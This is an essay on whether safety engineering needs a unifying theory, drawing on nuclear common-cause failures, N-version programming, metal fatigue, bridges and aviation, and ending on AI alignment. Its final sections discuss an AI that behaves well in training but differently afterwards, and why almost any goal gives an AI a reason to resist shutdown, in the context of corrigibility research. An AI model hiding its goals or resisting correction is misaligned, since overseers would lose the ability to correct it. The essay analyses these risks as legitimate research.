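Apostolakis himself writes that regulators should use calculated probabilities alongside traditional requirements such as safety margins and backup systems, not as a replacement for them. He approves of analysts' reluctance to assign failure rates to software. He also says that the calculations can't yet account for a bad safety culture and deal poorly with mistakes that operators make during an accident. He makes a good case for keeping probability as one method among several, but not for the stronger claim that engineers could derive the other methods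 from it.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

For most individual plants, the accident record can't show whether the calculated probability is right. As Rae and his co-authors point out, if analysts predict one accident in a million years, forty years without one is almost no evidence that they are right. They describe an ideal experiment in which many teams would build the same system in parallel and then count accidents for decades, but nobody could afford it.

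Researchers could learn more from common events. Before a plant opens, its analysts could publish how often they expect each pump to stop, each valve to stick and each backup system to fail when needed. With ten years of records from a few hundred plants, anyone could check whether events given a probability of 1 in 100 happened about that often. Bad results would show that the totals for rare disasters can't be trusted, but good results wouldn't prove those totals right, since they also depend on how failures combine.

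A large group of similar plants can also provide evidence about rarer accidents. With about 400 reactors operating, a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies one every 50 years, while a rate of one per 4,000 implies one every 10 years. A few decades of records can begin to distinguish between these rates, as long as everyone agrees beforehand which reactors and accidents to count.

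Apostolakis's claim needs a different test. Researchers could give the same design to many teams, randomly assigning some to calculate probabilities and the rest to use the same diagrams without numbers. They could then compare how many distinct ways to an accident each team found, and whether its recommended changes dealt with the problems that later occurred in operation. If the teams with numbers did clearly better for the same cost, the calculations would be worth doing even if their totals were inaccurate. Rae and his co-authors found no controlled comparison of this kind in their literature search.

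## Whether safeguards fail independently

Engineers with good records for every pump and valve can still badly misjudge a plant's safety if they are wrong about how often several safeguards fail together. This matters most to people who see safety engineering as a collection of methods. They accept that each method is imperfect and rely on *defence in depth*, the use of several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. Nobody needs a theory that explains all the safeguards if they fail in different circumstances, but adding more may achieve very little if the same circumstances defeat every one.

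### The beta-factor model

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several safeguards from a single cause, such as bad grease that jams two relief valves. Engineers often estimate its probability with the *beta-factor model*, in which β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes it shares with the other redundant components. This β is unrelated to the reliability index that structural engineers call β.

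Suppose two channels, each with its own sensors and controls, can shut down a reactor, and each fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on 1 demand in a million. If a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, then β is 0.1. With Q for the failure probability of one channel, the calculation becomes:

P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

With shared causes included, the two channels fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as if they failed independently. Shared causes account for more than 99% of these joint failures, so engineers would gain almost nothing by reducing the other failures. A third channel wouldn't help either, because in this model a shared cause disables every channel. If the channels failed independently, a third would reduce joint failures to one in a billion demands.

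NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) notes that real shared causes often leave some components working, and describes models with more parameters that allow for this. For example, if only half of a channel's shared failures involve all three channels, all three fail together about once in 20,000 demands.

Engineers can do these calculations without knowing how the shared failures happen. The NRC's guide reports that estimates of β don't vary much between very different types of component, so an engineer can make a rough estimate for a new pump from records of old ones. IEC 61508 provides a checklist for estimating β from a system's design and operation. This fits the toolkit view, since engineers are using a rule of thumb instead of a theory. But the results depend almost entirely on β, and the records used to estimate it come from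 familiar equipment.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were resealing a hole in a wall after running extra cables through it. According to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), they used a candle flame to check the temporary seal for air leaks. The polyurethane seal caught fire.

The hole led out of the cable spreading room, where cables for two reactors ran beneath their shared control room. Each reactor had backup safety equipment, split into two divisions so that one could take over from the other. NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* gives the sequence of events for one reactor. The fire started at about 12:20, and some 20 minutes later the operators noticed instruments behaving oddly. They shut the reactor down at 12:51. At 12:54 they lost electrical boards that powered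 its cooling systems, which the reactor still needed because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that circuits in both divisions failed, which nobody had expected. Lochbaum (2016) recounts in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. The operators kept Unit 1's core cool by lowering the reactor's pressure and improvising with a pump from another part of the plant.

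The pumps' cables ran close enough together for one fire to reach them all. Testing the pumps individually could not have revealed this danger, because the pumps themselves weren't faulty. The NRC's guide calls such a connection a *coupling mechanism* and lists three broad kinds: equipment can depend on the same supplies, stand in the same place, or rely on the same people and procedures.

Engineers can often break a coupling without knowing what will go wrong. In one of the guide's examples, a crew services three pumps a month apart and tests each one a month after its service. If the crew makes a mistake on the first pump, the test will probably reveal it before they can repeat it on the third. The schedule protects against many different mistakes, including ones nobody has thought of.

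After the fire, the NRC wrote rules to address the coupling. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, owners had to show that at least one system could still cool the core after a fire in any one area. They needed to know where the cables ran and how fire spreads, but not a general theory of reactor accidents. The rules covered only fire, so a plant could meet them and still lose every cooling system to a flood.

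### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers can protect cables by moving them apart, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes wherever they run. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and a majority vote decides between the results. Supporters hoped that several ordinary versions could together make an extremely reliable system. Some suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

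This would work as well as they hoped only if the versions failed independently. Leveson, who later developed STAMP, and John Knight tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for an imaginary missile defence system. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

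The students worked alone from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. After they tested their own programs, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. If something unusual happened every ten minutes, a million unusual events would represent about 20 years of use.

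Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, but this happened on 1,255. Three or more would have failed together on less than one test, on average, but this happened on 704, including two tests in which eight programs failed.

The programmers often made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. The programs also had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one point is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Working at different universities didn't prevent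 shared faults, since every one found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

Voting still helped. The average program failed about once in 1,400 tests, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed about once in 25,000. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once in a million tests, or about forty times less often than they did. Some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

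### The criticism and the reply

The strongest critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They blamed the result on casual methods. They argued that the student programmers had followed no required development process, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was so small that one program took only 327 lines. Avizienis and Lyu pointed to their own experiment with six versions, in which the team removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted and only one pair of faults was identical.

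In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson argued that low quality couldn't explain the result, because their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students tested their own programs, which also had to pass the 200 tests to enter the experiment. The Pascal version in Avizienis and Lyu's experiment was also small by industrial standards, at 1,288 lines, and the specification for all six versions ran to 64 pages because it prescribed many of the algorithms. Knight and Leveson thought this left the programmers little room to write different programs.

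They also objected to counting identical faults. A voting system's reliability depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and two quite different faults can make that happen. Avizienis and Lyu had not reported a test for such shared failures.

The most useful evidence came from a further experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. David Eckhardt of NASA led the team, which included Kelly. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions using a method close to the one UCLA recommended. Knight and Leveson report that failures were again not independent. On average, a group of three versions failed about a thirtieth as often as a single version.

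The critics were right that students writing a small program may not represent industry, but the same objection applies to the critics' own experiments. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and said that N-version programming might still be useful. After the NASA result, anyone who relies on independence should have to provide evidence for it.

### Why separate programmers fail together

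Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that versions of a program can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers never influence one another.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Suppose θ(x) is 0 for 99 inputs in 100, the easy ones, and 0.1 for the other, which is hard. A single version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two versions both fail on a tenth of a tenth of the hard inputs, or 1 input in 10,000 overall. This matches the result for the two reactor channels with β at 0.1, although no shared event, such as a fire or a bad batch of grease, has affected both versions. When one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

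In general, if E stands for an average over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if they failed independently. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is positive unless every input is equally hard, so failures are more likely to coincide, on average, than independence implies. Making programs more reliable doesn't by itself solve this problem.

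Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for an invented population of programs that they considered reasonable. Five versions with a majority vote failed about 100 times less often than one version, but would have failed more than 100,000 times less often if their failures had been independent. To get below 1 failure in a billion, a designer would need 17 versions instead of 5.

This theory does well on the prediction test because it specifies when redundancy will help less than expected, and why. It is much less useful for calculating the reliability of a real system, because nobody can measure θ for a new program without paying many teams to write it. AI has made this cheaper, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions written by language models. But these versions may fail together quite often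 if the same inputs are hard for all the models.

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method now has its own difficulty, θA or θB, and the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

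The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose each method has trouble with 1 input in 100, and a tenth of its versions fail on each of them. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, one version from each method will fail together on 1 input in 10,000, as before. If they share only half of their hard inputs, the figure is 1 in 20,000. If they share none, the two versions never fail together, whereas independent versions sometimes would.

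This gives designers a reason to choose methods with different weaknesses, but they have to check whether the weaknesses really differ. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance from experimental data and found it positive for the Knight and Leveson programs and negative in another, rather contrived case. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also warn that two versions written with the best method may be safer than one good version and one poor one.

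Keeping teams apart has drawbacks too. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, though the aircraft's approval to fly did not depend on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping versions separate would have meant restricting conversations between software and system engineers. Those conversations help catch mistakes in the requirements, which would otherwise affect every version. If two teams had written the braking logic for the Airbus at Warsaw from the same requirements, both versions would have kept the spoilers locked.

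### Whether a theory of shared causes is enough

Safety engineering can still be a collection of methods even if safeguards don't fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, three imperfect programs used together were about 18 times as reliable as one, without a theory of programming. But people who combine safeguards can't simply multiply their failure rates unless they have some theory of what the safeguards share. The same is true of techniques for aligning AI.

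For physical equipment, engineers can have such a theory without understanding the whole system. They can trace the cables, separate the rooms and stagger the maintenance, using local theories of fire or flooding where needed. Knight and Leveson wrote that hardware designers already search for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them, and suggested that software engineers might need to do something similar. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) attempt this for control-system software in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, looking for features that could make redundant components fail together. Most earlier models rely on operating records, which new software doesn't have.

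Design mistakes are harder to deal with because engineers don't know in advance which inputs programmers will get wrong. They can, however, choose safeguards that work on different principles. A boiler might have a program that limits its temperature and a metal plug that melts and releases the steam if the program fails. No programming mistake can stop the plug from melting, and the plug's designer doesn't have to understand the program. But both will fail if somebody has overestimated the temperature the boiler can stand.

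Engineers can't be sure that they have found every shared cause of this kind. They can test whether two safeguards together are ten times as good as one, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for a target of one failure in a billion hours, nobody can justify independence by experiment or reasonably treat it as an axiom. Testing the combined system would take as long as testing one program to the same standard, and separate versions were supposed to avoid that long test.

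## Whether theory came before or after safety improved

Engineers who can't test their safeguards for long enough can look for a theory of how the safeguards will fail, or build carefully and learn from what goes wrong. Engineers in the older fields did both, often at the same time, so it helps to ask what theory contributed in each case.

Theory can start progress, explain it afterwards, or extend it to conditions that nobody has tried, and germ theory did all three. Joseph Lister began treating wounds with carbolic acid in 1865 because he had read Louis Pasteur's work on microbes. Nicolas Appert had worked out how to preserve food in sealed, heated jars half a century before Pasteur, and germ theory explained why his method worked. Around 1920, canners began to use the theory to calculate how long to heat foods they had never canned before.

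Research priorities depend on which role theory plays in progress. If theory usually starts progress, people without a theory should look for one first. If it usually explains progress afterwards, they can start with practice. If it mainly extends progress, they need it most when a new system is very unlike the old ones.

### Steam boilers

James Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressures would have given more power at lower cost, but Watt thought the risk of explosion was unacceptable. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines anyway, and steamboat boilers began to explode. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Leveson tells this history in an early 1990s paper comparing steam engines with software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety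 Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

Engineers quickly learned how steam behaves in an engine's cylinder, but they knew much less about how pressure builds in a boiler or how corrosion weakens it. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt when the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Many operators had little training, and owners could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

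The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years studying the explosions, with the US government's first grant for technological research. Its researchers disproved popular theories about why boilers exploded, published guidelines for building them and urged Congress to regulate them. A law that made negligent owners compensate victims' families didn't reduce the explosions. In 1852 Congress passed a stronger law, which required boiler tests and licences for engineers, and steamboat accidents fell. The law didn't cover locomotives or factory boilers, which continued to have accidents.

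Engineers on land and on water had the same science, so the law probably explains most of the difference. A comparison between countries supports this. Britain enforced high standards for boilers in the late nineteenth century, and by 1905 explosions there killed 14 people a year, compared with 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice as many people and perhaps more boilers per person, but that can hardly explain a 27-fold difference. Insurers also helped, because they had a financial reason to inspect boilers and keep records of explosions. Marten, the chief engineer of one insurer, published its collection in 1872 as *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*.

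Leveson concludes that safe high-pressure engines needed a deeper scientific foundation, and that software engineers should spend less time inventing tools and more time testing whether their tools work. Her history supports the second point better than the first. The Franklin Institute's experiments were useful science, but steamboats became safer before engineers understood how boilers generate steam, which they did not until well after 1850. Hoare's 1996 paper on reliability without proof describes a similar path in software.

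She also recommends keeping designs simple, which doesn't require a new theory. The Canadian utility Ontario Hydro wrote a nuclear shutdown program of about 6,000 lines, short enough for its engineers to check with formal methods. The equivalent system planned for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, replaced the usual hardware interlocks with software, and put hardware devices back only after the machine had given patients massive overdoses.

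### Broken axles

By 1853 some operators of horse-drawn mail coaches were replacing axles after 60,000 kilometres, while others inspected them after 70,000 kilometres and welded any cracks, according to Schütz's *A History of Fatigue* (1996). They had noticed that cracks mainly appeared where an axle's thickness changed. They could set rules for replacement and inspection without knowing why an axle that had carried the same load for years might suddenly break.

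Railways put far more repeated bending on their axles. On 8 May 1842 a locomotive axle broke on a train from Versailles to Paris, and about 60 people died. August Wöhler, an engineer at a Prussian railway, wrote that builders had used experience to judge how thick an axle must be never to fail, and that it was embarrassing when large numbers broke. People blamed the earth's magnetism, or thought that vibration had turned the metal into crystals.

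Wöhler measured the loads on railway axles over 22,000 kilometres, using a device that scratched each axle's bending onto a zinc plate. He then built machines to bend metal samples repeatedly until they broke. By 1870 he had shown that a load that metal can easily carry once can break it when repeated many times, and that the range of stress matters more than the peak stress. He recommended a safety factor of two for strength and another factor of two for repeated loading.

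In this case, a local theory did start progress, although accidents had prompted Wöhler to look for it. He could predict when a smooth bar would break but not how a crack grows, so he asked for separate tests of riveted joints and sharply notched parts. Railways were also slow to benefit. Schütz notes that English newspapers in 1887 were still reporting the "most serious railway accident of the week", often the result of fatigue. Much later, Hillmansen and Smith reported in *Assessing Fatigue Crack Growth in Railway Axles* that only one or two axles a year had broken in Britain over 30 years.

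### Ships that broke in two

In 1920, the English engineer Alan Griffith began to explain how cracks grow. Glass is roughly a hundred times weaker than it should be, given the strength of the bonds between its atoms, and he attributed this to tiny flaws. When a crack lengthens, the stretched glass around it relaxes and releases energy, but making the new surfaces takes energy. The crack runs if the energy released is at least as much as the energy needed. A crack four times as long therefore runs at half the stress, and Griffith confirmed this pattern by bursting glass tubes and bulbs.

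Engineers who worked with metal largely ignored Griffith until the early 1950s (Erdogan, 2000, *Fracture mechanics*). They had a sensible reason, because metal stretches permanently at the tip of a crack, and this absorbs about a thousand times as much energy as creating the crack's surfaces.

Meanwhile, American shipyards were welding together thousands of cargo ships and tankers for the Second World War. On the night of 16 January 1943, the new tanker Schenectady broke in two at its dock in still water. TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker* reports that 970 of 4,694 wartime ships developed fractures. Most of the fractures were not disasters, but Cushing (2016), in *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*, cites the official investigation's finding that 25 ships broke completely across the deck or bottom and that structural failures killed 26 people.

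The investigators blamed notches, such as bad welds and sharp corners, in steel that became brittle in the cold. They also found that better designs, better workmanship and alterations to existing ships had already made fractures less common. Some alterations, such as riveted straps placed to stop a crack from spreading, only limited the damage. After the tanker Capitan broke in two in December 1948, a US government committee called such barriers "only a defensive solution" in a letter printed with Williams and Meyerson (1949), *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*. The committee said that research had yielded no other remedy for existing ships.

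By the early 1950s engineers also had a rule of thumb for choosing steel. They broke a notched bar with a pendulum and measured how much energy the bar absorbed. In wartime ship steel, brittle cracks could start below the temperature at which the bar absorbed 20 joules. When steelmakers changed the alloy or the heat treatment, the energy required for safety rose. The rule summarized experience with one family of steels well, but nobody could tell from it when it would stop working.

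### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954, one broke up over the Mediterranean. Engineers modified several things that might have caused the accident, and the Comets resumed flying on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another broke up near Naples. The modifications had failed because nobody yet knew what had caused the first accident.

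Investigators then put a third Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) reports that the aircraft failed after 1,231 pressurisations in service and another 1,825 in the tank. A fatigue crack had started at the corner of an escape hatch. The skin there also bent outwards, which probably raised the stress. Designers of that period would not have included this bending in their calculations, but the test included it automatically because the investigators used a whole aircraft.

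Designers at first aimed for a *safe life*, which meant retiring a part before it could crack. In the late 1950s airliner designers added *fail-safe* design, in which, if one part breaks, others can carry the load until an inspector finds the damage. This is a form of defence in depth, and designers could check much of it by testing damaged structures.

It depended on inspectors finding the damage in time. In 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter operated by Dan Air lost half its tailplane while approaching Lusaka. The crack had started where the designers didn't expect one. Inspectors probably couldn't have seen it until one part had broken completely, and the remaining parts didn't hold long enough after that. Lincoln, who worked on structures for the US Air Force, writes that the Air Force had learned the same lesson from the crash of an F-4 fighter in 1973.

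### What stress intensity made possible

In the 1950s George Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory found a way to use Griffith's idea for metals. If the zone of permanently stretched metal is small compared with the crack, engineers can calculate how severely the crack loads the metal around its tip without knowing exactly what happens inside that zone. He called this measure the *stress intensity factor*, K. For a crack running right through a wide plate:

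K = σ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress pulling the plate apart and a is half the length of the crack. The crack spreads rapidly when K reaches a critical value, the metal's *fracture toughness*, which engineers can measure in a laboratory.

A steel plate with a toughness of 60 (in megapascals times the square root of a metre) under a stress of 150 megapascals can survive a crack up to about 10 centimetres long. A designer might switch to a stronger steel to double the stress, but stronger steels are often less tough. At twice the stress and half the toughness, the plate will break once a crack is about 6 millimetres long, though a designer who looked only at strength would think it was just as safe as the first.

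The formula changes with the shape of the part and the crack, but two cracks with the same K load the metal at their tips in the same way. Engineers can therefore use a small sample to predict how a wing will behave. In 1955 Boeing asked Paul Paris, who had just finished a master's degree, to make sure that its new 707 wouldn't fail like the Comets. Paris recalls in *A Brief History of the Crack Tip Stress Intensity Factor* that he knew nothing about fracture and read some 120 papers, but only Irwin's made sense to him. He later realised that the swing in K during each cycle of loading should determine how fast a fatigue crack grows. By 1959 he had supporting data from three independent sources, but three leading journals rejected his paper.

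The US Air Force needed this theory ten years later. On 22 December 1969, an F-111 with 107 flight hours lost a wing under less than half the load it was designed for. The steel had contained a flaw 23 millimetres long since it was manufactured. The Air Force could not find every such flaw in its other aircraft by inspection, or wait to see which aircraft had them.

Its engineers cooled each aircraft to −40°C, where the steel was less tough, and put it under a high load. An aircraft that survived could not contain a crack above a certain size. The engineers then assumed that it had a crack just below that size and calculated how long the crack would take to become dangerous. The wartime shipbuilders could make a fracture less likely or stop it from spreading, but they could not calculate how long a ship with a hidden crack would stay safe.

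In 1974 the Air Force required new designs to follow a similar approach, called *damage tolerance*. Manufacturers had to assume that critical parts already contained cracks, such as one of 1.27 millimetres at a bolt hole, and show that these would grow slowly enough. Regulators later applied damage tolerance to airliners. Railways use the same theory to schedule inspections. By Hillmansen and Smith's typical figures, doubling the swing in K makes a crack in an axle grow about 21 times as fast. Inspectors usually check an axle about three times in the period a detectable crack would take to break it, so that if they miss the crack once, they have another chance to find it.

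This is the clearest case of a local theory doing something that practice could not. But Irwin and Paris had most of the theory before the F-111 crashed, and the Air Force changed its rules only after the crash. Schütz observes that fatigue failures in service have always led to major advances in the subject.

The theory also has gaps. Schütz writes that Paris's formula for crack growth leaves out the average stress and the level below which cracks don't grow, and that nobody had conclusively solved the problem of loads that vary from cycle to cycle. In 1988 an old Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 5.5 metres of its cabin roof when many small cracks in a row of rivet holes suddenly joined up. One specialist had discussed this danger less than a year before, but poor maintenance had let the cracks grow unnoticed. Since 2011 American regulators have required full-scale fatigue tests, not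 just calculations, to find out when such widespread cracking begins in large airliners.

### Bridges that outgrew their theory

In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker looked for patterns in 143 structural accidents. They found a series of famous bridge failures in which engineers had made a successful type of bridge longer or more slender, until a factor that had been unimportant in earlier bridges caused one to collapse.

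| Bridge | Year | What destroyed it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, Chester | 1847 | Iron beams buckled sideways and twisted | 5 |
| Tay, Dundee | 1879 | A gale pushed the bridge over | About 75 |
| Quebec | 1907 | Compressed steel members buckled | 75 |
| Tacoma Narrows, Washington | 1940 | Wind set the deck oscillating | 0 |
| Milford Haven and West Gate | 1970 | Thin, slightly imperfect steel plates buckled | 39 |

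The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fits the pattern best. In the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied suspension bridges that wind had destroyed and added stiff trusses and extra cables to his own. These worked so well that later designers stopped thinking about the danger of wind and gradually left out the trusses and cables. Brady reports in *The 30 year failure cycle* that the Tacoma Narrows deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, against 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, and that its span was more than twice as long relative to its width. It collapsed in a 42-mile-per-hour wind. The investigators found that the designer, Leon Moisseiff, had followed accepted practice at the time.

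Both sides of the dispute over theory can cite the Tacoma Narrows collapse. Moisseiff and his colleagues had good methods for calculating how a deck would respond to traffic and a steady wind, but those methods didn't account for the oscillation. More experience didn't help, because each successful bridge made engineers more confident in leaving out Roebling's trusses. They also had warnings, since the wind was already moving several newer suspension bridges. But they had no record of why the trusses were there. A unifying theory should supply that reason, because it can be used to predict when a method will fail, but a well-kept file of old accidents would supply it too.

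The pattern is less convincing for some of the other bridges. Henry Petroski notes in American Scientist (2004) that none of the Tay Bridge's spans was longer than engineers had built before. Its designer had assumed barely a fifth of the wind force that may have hit the bridge the night it fell, and the head of the inquiry called it "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". The consulting engineer for the Quebec Bridge never visited the site. Mathematicians had understood the buckling of simple columns since the eighteenth century, so ignorance of existing theory and poor supervision were at least as important as a gap in the theory.

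The collapses happened about 30 years apart, perhaps because each generation of engineers forgot what the previous one had learned. Sibly and Walker offered this only as a point for discussion. Petroski extended the cycle and speculated that a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers, might fail around 2000. No cable-stayed bridge did, so he counted the swaying of two new footbridges in Paris and London instead. Neither footbridge fell down, and counting swaying as failure makes the cycle too flexible to test.

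The footbridges still illustrate the broader pattern. Walkers push slightly sideways at half the rate of their steps, which had never mattered much before but did on these long, light spans. When a bridge began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance and pushed it further. Before the Paris bridge opened, 150 people had danced on it to test for dangerous vibrations, but it still swayed on its first day.

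In his book on bridge failures, reviewed in The Happy Pontist's *Failed Bridges* (2010), Joachim Scheer found hardly any that a more detailed calculation would have prevented. Engineers had usually not considered the danger at all. Theory is much more useful once they know about a danger. After the Tacoma Narrows collapse, they studied how wind moves long decks, and this research helped them build Japan's Akashi Kaikyo Bridge, whose main span of 1,991 metres is more than twice as long as that of Tacoma Narrows. Engineers can also reduce a danger without fully understanding it. When wind and rain shook the cables of cable-stayed bridges, they fitted dampers that stopped most of the movement, although Petroski warned that they still didn't fully understand its cause.

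### The airline record

Commercial aviation probably has the best safety record of these fields. Arnold Barnett of MIT estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk therefore roughly halved every decade for almost fifty years. Such a steady fall looks more like the result of many separate improvements than of one discovery.

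Some of these improvements came from ordinary engineering. Manufacturers built more reliable engines, and simulators let pilots practise emergencies too dangerous to try in the air. Others came directly from accident investigations. In 1978 a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear problem. Airlines later trained junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen. The training used some psychology, but nobody derived it from a general theory of accidents.

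Sometimes a crash investigation produced a new theory that led to progress against one kind of accident. After a Boeing 727 crashed while landing in New York in 1975, the meteorologist Ted Fujita proposed that a small, violent column of falling air had pushed it down. Many of his colleagues doubted that such columns, now called microbursts, were strong enough near the ground to bring down a plane, until he measured them in 1978. Airlines could then train pilots to escape from microbursts, and airports could install radar designed to detect them.

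Investigation's share of the total fall is hard to estimate because engines, training, weather forecasting and air traffic control all improved at the same time. Investigation probably did most to determine which problems engineers worked on. It was especially effective because airlines fly a few types of aircraft tens of millions of times a year, so lessons from one crash can protect many later flights.

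Airlines can also learn before anyone dies, if pilots report their near misses. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew misread the instructions for approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and nearly hit a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. American regulators soon required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses from crews at every airline.

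## What AI safety researchers expect

Airlines could learn from near misses because the crews survived to report them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2022 that AI developers can experiment freely on weak systems, but that their first serious mistake with an AI capable of killing everyone would leave no survivors to learn from it. Other AI safety researchers expect a more ordinary history, in which many imperfect safeguards gradually improve. Most of them support their view with examples from older fields, with varying accuracy.

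### A textbook from the future

Yudkowsky thinks *alignment*, or getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend, can be solved. He thinks researchers could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turned out to work reliably. But he also holds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core and alignment doesn't. It seems odd to say that alignment has no simple core if its solutions are simple.

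The two claims are compatible. The textbook contains what people could write down after a century of trying, while the claim about cores concerns what training produces without that knowledge. Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting it until its behaviour scores well. An AI with a false picture of the world keeps making mistakes, so training pushes very different systems towards the same general skill at reasoning. Nothing corrects an AI's goals in the same way. An AI whose goal is to help people and one whose only goal is a high score may behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards.

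Yudkowsky thinks intelligence can easily arise without anyone designing it, but alignment almost never will, even though the method for achieving it may be simple to learn once someone has found it.

The textbook Yudkowsky describes might not contain a unifying theory. He writes of simple ideas in the plural, and if nobody could derive them from one another, the book would describe a very good collection of methods.

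His main historical example comes from machine learning. Each unit in a neural network applies a function to the signal it receives. For decades most researchers used an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which made networks with many layers hard to train. They later switched to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a simpler function that works much better. It passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

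Kunihiko Fukushima used the rectified linear function (ReLU) in a network in 1969, although Yudkowsky writes as if the idea came decades late. Only the evidence that it made deep networks easier to train came late. The example shows that a simple solution can exist long before people recognise it, and that they may need experiments more than new ideas.

### Whether corrigibility has a simple core

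Even if alignment as a whole has no simple core, part of it might have one. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* suggests that *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, including by switching it off, may have a "relatively simple core or central principle". A corrigible AI would see itself as an unfinished design that may contain errors, and would want its designers to be able to find and fix them. This principle might be the same if aliens were building the AI, whereas human values depend on the details of human history.

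An AI that accepts being shut down is hard to build because almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on. A robot built to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody turns it off. An AI whose only goal is to be switched off is easy to design but useless. MIRI's researchers tried and failed to find a formula for an AI that would do useful work and accept being shut down without trying to cause the shutdown.

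Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, proposed in *0. CAST* (2024) that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only ultimate goal. In a debate on the podcast Doom Debates, he called it a "core generator", from which honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness would follow. Such a goal would pass the derivation test. For example, a corrigible AI would pull the person in charge of it out of the path of a car, because a dead person can't correct it, but it wouldn't lock them in a tower for safety, because that would take away their control. If developers instead gave the AI separate rules for being helpful and being harmless, they would also need to specify which takes priority when the rules conflict.

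Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher who took the other side, said he had more trouble seeing a simple core. He would still aim for corrigibility before trying to give an AI human values, because developers could then fix their other mistakes. Harms suggested asking many people or AIs what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in various situations. Agreement would be evidence of a single concept. But people might agree about personal assistants and shutdown buttons and still disagree about the strange situations a superintelligence could create. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms in October 2025, noted that essentially no empirical work had followed from the proposal.

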